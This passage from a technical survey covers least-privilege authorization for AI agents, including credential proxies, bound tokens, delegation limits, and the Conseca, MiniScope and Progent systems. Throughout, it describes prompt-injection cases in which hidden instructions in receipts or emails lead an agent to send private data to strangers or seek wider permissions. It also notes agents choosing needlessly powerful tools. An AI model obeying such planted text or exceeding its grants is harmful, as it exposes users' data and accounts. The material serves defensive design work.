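3. The proxy fetches the real key and makes the request to the service itself.
4. The proxy returns only the service's answer.

Keeping the key outside also helps if the agent escapes part of its sandbox. *Airlock* (2026) routes an agent's network and file operations through a separate protected virtual machine. The design aims to keep the agent from accessing the user's credentials even if it reaches the network some other way.

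A proxy protects the account less well than the key, because a misled agent can still try to send a message through it, and the proxy will add the real key if its rules allow the request. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter system, SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of one operation, and the program that holds the credentials then carries out only an operation that matches it.

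### Tying authority to one connection

Attackers can steal tokens as well as keys. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grimlock*, propose a token that works only on the connection it was issued for. Each agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, which can prove what software it started with. When one agent contacts another, the system takes these steps:

1. eBPF programs redirect the agent's traffic to a guard on the same host, so the agent can't go around it.
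2. The guard opens an encrypted connection to the guard on the other agent's host.
3. The guards derive a code from the connection's secrets, a fresh random number, the intended recipient and the requested permissions.
4. The receiving side proves what software it is running, in a statement that includes a hash of this code. A verifier checks the statement and issues a short-lived token for the connection.
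5. The receiving guard checks the token before it passes any data to its agent.

A copied token fails on any other connection because each connection has a different code. The eBPF redirection also lets the guard identify the sandbox that sent a request, which it can't do from an ordinary token. A misled agent can still misuse its own connection within its permissions. Wu and colleagues describe the design but report no measurements.

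### When a precise grant becomes a general one

A token can be genuine, current and correctly narrowed and still allow something Alice never approved. Zhou and Zhang's example of a mail credential that omits the recipient shows how this happens. They express the requirement that such a credential breaks as a containment condition:

- α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Let P be the policy the user approved, and M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow, α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The controls may allow less than the policy permits but never more, so α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧ must hold.

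For Alice, the only delivery in ⟦P⟧ is sending this summary to the accountant. If M(P) is a token for "send mail", then E(M(P)) also includes sending the receipts to a stranger. That effect is outside ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails. Either the service or a proxy in front of it must check the recipient and content.

Both options require an accurate description of what each request does. Hassan's default rule uses the HTTP method, which indicates a web request's kind of operation, and treats every POST request as an action with consequences. In Hassan's survey of the CAMARA API catalogue, 57 of the 138 POST operations had names that suggested they only read data, so the rule would block some harmless requests.

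Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which list what a tool may read, what it may send and to whom, and what it may change. A contract that leaves out an effect would let unauthorised actions through. A contract also needs updating when its tool changes, for instance if a new version starts forwarding data to an outside service.

### Two permissions for one purchase

Suppose Alice lets her agent buy one scanner, and the agent asks two sub-agents to find a good price. Each sub-agent has a token for one purchase. If each buys a scanner, both stay within their limits, but Alice gets two scanners instead of the one she authorized.

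To prevent this, the sub-agents need a shared count outside their tokens. A service could check the count before each purchase and reduce it afterwards, but both sub-agents might check while it still showed one purchase left. Zhou and Zhang recommend atomic reservation, which checks the count and reserves the purchase in a single indivisible step:

| Event | Purchases left | Result |
|---|---|---|
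| Sub-agent A requests a purchase | 1 → 0 | The system reserves it for A |
| Sub-agent B requests a purchase | 0 | The system refuses |
| A's purchase goes through | 0 | The reservation becomes final |

If the shop confirms that A's purchase failed, the system can make the reserved purchase available again. If A's connection times out, the purchase may have gone through, so the system should keep the reservation until the outcome is clear. A retry should carry the same identifier as the original request, so that the shop can recognise the duplicate. Preventing duplicate purchases is harder with agents than with ordinary software, because after a timeout an agent may change its plan and try another shop, which wouldn't recognise the identifier.

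Hassan's draft includes a shared count of this kind. The receiving service identifies the chain by a hash of the first link's signature, so adding a sub-agent doesn't create a new budget. But each service keeps its own count, so Alice's sub-agents can still buy two scanners if they use two shops that don't share their counts.

### Revoking work in progress

Revocation can stop future requests, but it may not stop one that the agent has already sent. If Alice changes her mind about the report, the effect depends on how far the email has got:

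| State of the email | Effect of revoking the agent's permission |
|---|---|
| Not yet sent | The system blocks it |
| Submitted to the mail service | It may still go out unless the service can cancel it |
| Delivered | None |
| Unknown, because the connection timed out | The system blocks a retry, but Alice doesn't know whether the first attempt worked |

In the last case, the system has to query the mail service for the outcome of the original request. The system should also keep a record of the request and the permission that authorized it, even after Alice revokes that permission.

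Sweeney requires the delegation server to cancel a token within one second and all the tokens derived from it within five. The server must also reject any request in progress at its proxy that uses a revoked token. This would stop Alice's agent and its sub-agents quickly, but the server can't recall a message that the proxy has already passed to the mail service.

### Should delegation have a maximum depth?

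Sweeney recommends delegation chains of at most five steps because long chains make revocation and auditing harder. Hassan requires each receiving service to set a maximum chain length, partly to limit the work of checking a chain.

Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that limiting how many times authority can be passed on can make systems less secure. Suppose someone at the limit may read and change a database, and wants to query it with a program they don't fully trust. The limit stops them from giving the program a read-only token, so they may hand over their own credential instead. The program can then change the database in their name, and the log no longer shows which of them acted. A fixed limit can also break a working system when a company adds a step, such as a security check.

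Instead of blocking delegation, Karp would ask people not to delegate and let them break the rule if they give a reason, which the system records. This relies on most people wanting to follow the policy. It is a weaker safeguard for an AI agent, because a hidden instruction to delegate could also include a convincing reason.

But Karp's main objection applies to agents too. If Alice's parser had reached the limit, it might give the text-recognition service its own token for the whole folder instead of one for a single file. Landlock's limit of 16 layers could cause a similar problem on one machine. A high limit can still stop a runaway chain of sub-agents and keep the amount of checking under control. Where every step can only reduce authority, a low limit adds little protection and can prevent the reduction Alice needs.

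## Deciding how much authority a task needs

A sandbox, an agent account and a kernel monitor all need a policy, but some of the access a task requires becomes clear only during the task. Alice's agent finds out that it needs a bank statement only when it reaches the receipt in euros. A policy that is too narrow makes the task fail, while one that is too broad lets a hidden instruction do more damage.

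A developer or administrator can set the policy in advance, the user can decide at each step, software can derive a policy from the request, or the agent can propose its own rules.

### Fixed profiles

NVIDIA recommends a fixed profile with four tiers:

1. Block critical files outside the workspace, even if the user approves access.
2. Let the agent read and write inside the workspace, except for configuration files.
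3. Allow specific exceptions that the work requires, such as reading one particular SSH key.
4. Block everything else unless the user approves that case.

A fixed profile needs few prompts, and hostile text can't influence it. Alice only has to trust whoever wrote the profile. But the same profile has to cover every task, so it tends to allow too much. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, and found six that requested more access than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only functions for reading mail, but its permissions also let it change and delete mail. Those permissions covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough.

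More detailed profiles can reduce this problem. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025), developers use a language model to help prepare policies for different situations. The operating system picks the relevant rules at run time. If those rules block an action, the system can ask the user or suggest another approach to the agent.

### Asking the user at each step

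An agent runtime can also show Alice every tool call and wait for her approval. This adapts to any task, but it relies on her reading and understanding each request. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved nearly all such requests, but that doesn't show how often people would approve a harmful one.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes an experiment to measure this with real users. It would compare individual prompts with grouped, explained requests, some of which would come from prompt injections.

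Asking users for permission less often can reduce fatigue. Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope offers the same choices as phones: allow always, allow once, allow for this session, or don't allow. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, between 18% and 60% needed confirmation, depending on the user's habits. A user played by a language model had to confirm a quarter as often as under a system that asked about each type of operation separately. Neither result measures the quality of people's decisions.

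Reusing an approval can also be dangerous. NVIDIA considers "allow once, run many" inadequate for actions that break the sandbox's normal limits, while Zhou and Zhang would allow reuse as long as the new action stays within the original decision. If Alice approves sending a report to her accountant, that approval could reasonably cover a retry after the network fails. But if she approves "use the mail server" for the whole session, a misled agent could use that approval to email a stranger.

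### Conseca: a policy from trusted information

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, present Conseca, which writes a new policy for each task:

1. A language model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and information that the developer has marked as trusted. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or files.
2. For each tool, it writes whether the agent may use the tool, what arguments are acceptable, and why.
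3. Ordinary code checks every action against this policy. If it refuses an action, it gives the agent the reason.

For Alice, the policy could allow send_email only to the accountant's address and forbid deleting files. An instruction hidden in a receipt could not change the policy, because the model that writes it never reads the receipts.

The developer still has to decide what to trust. More information helps the model write a more precise policy, but it also gives attackers more ways to influence the policy. For example, the prototype trusts file names. Strangers may have chosen the names of Alice's downloaded receipts, so a file name could contain an instruction.

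Tsai and Bagdasarian compared Conseca with fixed policies on 20 computer tasks, averaging the results over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, no changes at all | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column reports a test in which the agent received a planted email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security problems. Without a policy, the agent did this even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test is small, but it shows that a policy for one task can be safer than a broad fixed profile without making the agent much less useful.

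Conseca has trouble granting access when the need for it appears only in untrusted data. For example, if a receipt was in euros, the policy model wouldn't have that information, so it would have no basis for allowing access to the bank statement.

### MiniScope: the smallest permissions for a plan

MiniScope starts from the agent's plan, a list of the tool calls it intends to make. It uses the permissions that online services already offer to outside applications. Many operations fall under several of these permissions, including 24 of the 37 in Google Calendar, so the best combination isn't always obvious. MiniScope chooses a set of permissions that covers every planned call while keeping this total as low as possible:

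- Σ cost(v) · x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope selects permission v and 0 if it doesn't. MiniScope weights each permission by the number of operations it allows. The user then approves any permissions the agent doesn't already have, and MiniScope checks each call against them.

MiniScope treats the agent as untrusted but relies on the user to notice an unreasonable permission request. Suppose Alice asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent's new plan needs permission to delete mail, so MiniScope prompts Alice. If the instruction were instead to send her receipts to a stranger, and she had already allowed the agent to send mail, MiniScope wouldn't prompt her, because it doesn't check the recipient.

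Zhu and colleagues also had language models choose the permissions. Commercial models from 2025 found the best set in 70–83% of cases, while two open models did so in 20–34%. The solver added only 1–6% to the total running time. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites another study in which leading models both omitted permissions that a task needed and granted unnecessary or sensitive ones. Telling a model to be more cautious would therefore not be enough, since it could then omit even more of the permissions it needs.

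### Progent: approval only for expansion

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes after tool calls. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, then compares the old and new policies. The change takes effect automatically unless the new policy would allow something the old one didn't, in which case it needs approval.

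Suppose Alice asks the agent to email "my accountant" without giving an address:

| Event | Proposed policy | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives the task | Read receipts and contacts, write the report, send mail to anyone | Starting policy |
| Agent finds the accountant's address | Send mail only to that address | No |
| Agent finds a receipt in euros | Also read ~/Bank | Yes |
| Agent reads a hidden instruction | Also send mail to a stranger | Yes |

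The agent should look up the address before it opens any receipts, because until then it may write to anyone. The solver can reliably detect both expansions in the last two rows, but it can't determine which one serves Alice.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent remained about as useful. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval. The test software automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, as a tired user might. The 1.0% rate therefore mainly reflects how rarely the policy model proposed the permissions an attacker needed, and it doesn't measure how well human approval works.

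No attacks succeeded with manual approval, but Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious user who would reject malicious recipients and unlimited money transfers. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9% without manual approval. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools that closely resembled legitimate ones, which a person might also have trouble recognising.

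*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that requests can be ambiguous and that someone can manipulate a prompt so that the permissions derived from it are too broad. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

### Least privilege depends on the plan

A system can find the smallest permissions for a plan and still grant more than the task requires, because another plan might need less. Suppose Alice's agent uses a model on her own computer, and some of her receipts are scans. The agent could extract the text with a local program or an online service:

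| Permission | Alice's grant | Local plan | Online plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ~/Receipts | yes | needed | needed |
| Upload receipts to the text-recognition service | no | | needed |
| Write to ~/Reports | yes | needed | needed |
| Send mail to the accountant | yes | needed | needed |

If both plans would produce a good enough report, the agent should choose the local one. Zhou and Zhang express this as a search for a plan π that satisfies two conditions:

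- π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve the goal g with at least quality q. A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set the user has granted. The online plan fails because it needs permission to upload, which is not in G.

If the agent submitted only the online plan to MiniScope, the solver would correctly report that the plan needed the upload permission. Alice might approve it without learning that she could avoid uploading her receipts.

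Agents don't reliably choose the less powerful option on their own. Parkinson and colleagues cite a benchmark of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the benchmark's developers removed cases where it was unclear which tool had less privilege.

Alice's euro receipt is one such unclear case. The agent could read her bank statement or look up an exchange rate online. Reading the statement exposes more private data, while looking up the rate requires a web connection that the agent could use to leak the receipts. Neither plan's permissions are a subset of the other's. MiniScope would choose by counting operations, but the count doesn't show which risk Alice would prefer. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such plans with their trade-offs.

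### Exploring before asking for more

An agent may need to look at the receipts before it can compare plans. Zhou and Zhang propose staged grants, which separate limited exploration from the rest of the work. For Alice, the stages could be:

1. *Explore.* The agent may read ~/Receipts but can't use the network or open other private folders. It finds the receipt in euros.
2. *Plan.* The agent looks for a way to finish with the permissions it has. It could offer to leave that amount in euros.
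3. *Request more.* If Alice wants the amount converted, the agent asks to read one bank statement. The request states exactly what extra access she would grant and whether a less intrusive option exists.

Staging limits what an attacker can do during exploration, but the agent still reads hostile text then. A hidden instruction could make the agent ask for all of ~/Bank and give a convincing reason. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want the explanation to come from trusted facts, such as the original task and the exact permissions requested, instead of from the agent.

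### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues also propose showing the agent what each permission "costs", so that it can choose a less powerful plan. In their design, called elastic least privilege, an agent has a small baseline of permissions and can request temporary additions within an envelope set by its owner. A ceiling forbids dangerous combinations of permissions, whatever the agent's budget.

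The cost per minute depends on the extra permissions that the agent holds:

- cost = s · Σ h · w

The weight w reflects a permission's power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination:

- s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that is already present. One rule forbids combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate outside or change something. Alice's receipts are untrusted and sensitive, so once the agent can read them, φ is 2/3 and s is 3. Reading a bank statement as well would use 3 units per minute if the agent had made no earlier requests.

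Extra permissions draw on the agent's budget, which refills over time. They end when their time limit expires, the agent gives them up or the budget runs out. With the paper's example budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 units per minute, an agent could use at most 900 units in an hour without further approval. Even without the multipliers, this would be enough for no more than 15 extra read permissions for the full hour.

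The researchers illustrated the idea with a simulated coding agent. It repaired a program using 93 units of its budget by reading first, requesting write access only when needed, and releasing that access after six minutes. Requesting read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units. In a simulated attack, the agent gained access to eight private code repositories before the budget stopped it, but the ceiling prevented it from publishing their contents.

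This illustration used chosen numbers and did not test whether real agents respond to costs. The budget also limits how long an agent has access but doesn't limit how much harm it can do, since the agent can leak a file in seconds.

The ceiling would prevent Alice's agent from emailing the accountant after reading the receipts, because sending the email would complete the forbidden combination. Ending the agent's access to the receipts wouldn't lift the restriction, which lasts for the whole session. Parkinson and colleagues would require either an exception for that message or a trusted program that passes sanitised information to a separate session.

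### Who may write the rules

ActPlane and ContractWarden both enforce policies in the kernel, but their designers disagree about whether a person must approve those policies. Zheng and colleagues argue that agents should write the rules because agents have the necessary details. For example, the instruction "Run the tests before committing" can't become a kernel rule until someone works out which command runs the tests. Of the 1,127 instructions in their study whose effects a system could observe, only 26% contained all the information needed to write a rule. The rest required information about the project or the current task.

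Having a model write the rules also saves work. It translated instructions into rules for about 3 cents each, compared with an estimated $11 for a software engineer. In a test on 21 coding tasks, an agent wrote the initial rules and made 110 changes to them as it worked. Its score for following the user's instructions was 9.9 points higher than without enforcement.

Zheng and colleagues treat the rules loaded before an agent starts as binding, but they treat the rules an agent writes for itself while running only as help for a cooperative agent. A model may write both kinds, so the main security question is whether a model's rules can become binding without a person's approval.

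Cui and colleagues reject this in ContractWarden, which uses only the settings Alice has confirmed and refuses an incomplete list. They treat her confirmation as the source of authority but don't claim that she will always choose correctly. Their tests didn't include people making these decisions.

The two approaches fail in different ways:

| Situation | ActPlane | ContractWarden |
|---|---|---|
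| A hidden instruction misleads the running agent | It may write useless rules for itself but can't weaken the binding ones | It can't change the settings Alice confirmed |
| The model that prepares the policy makes a mistake | A missing rule may leave the SSH keys unprotected | Alice can correct the suggestion |
| Alice is tired and approves everything | Binding rules written by a model still apply | A mistaken "allow" for ~/.ssh takes effect |

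ActPlane is therefore safer when the user is tired, as long as the model has written good rules. If the policy model is bad, ContractWarden is safer, provided that Alice checks its suggestions. In ActPlane's test on 361 office and personal tasks, the policy model wrote no active rules for 58 of them because the descriptions named no specific action that the kernel could control. Alice's request might have a similar problem, since she has no reason to mention her SSH keys when asking for a report.

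NVIDIA's highest tier offers a way to combine the approaches. Alice could block access to ~/.ssh once, in a rule that no later approval can override. A model could then draft the rules for each task, and the system would ask her only when the agent needed more access. This would protect her SSH keys even if she approved a request without reading it, but she could still give a misled agent access to her bank statements or let it email the wrong person.
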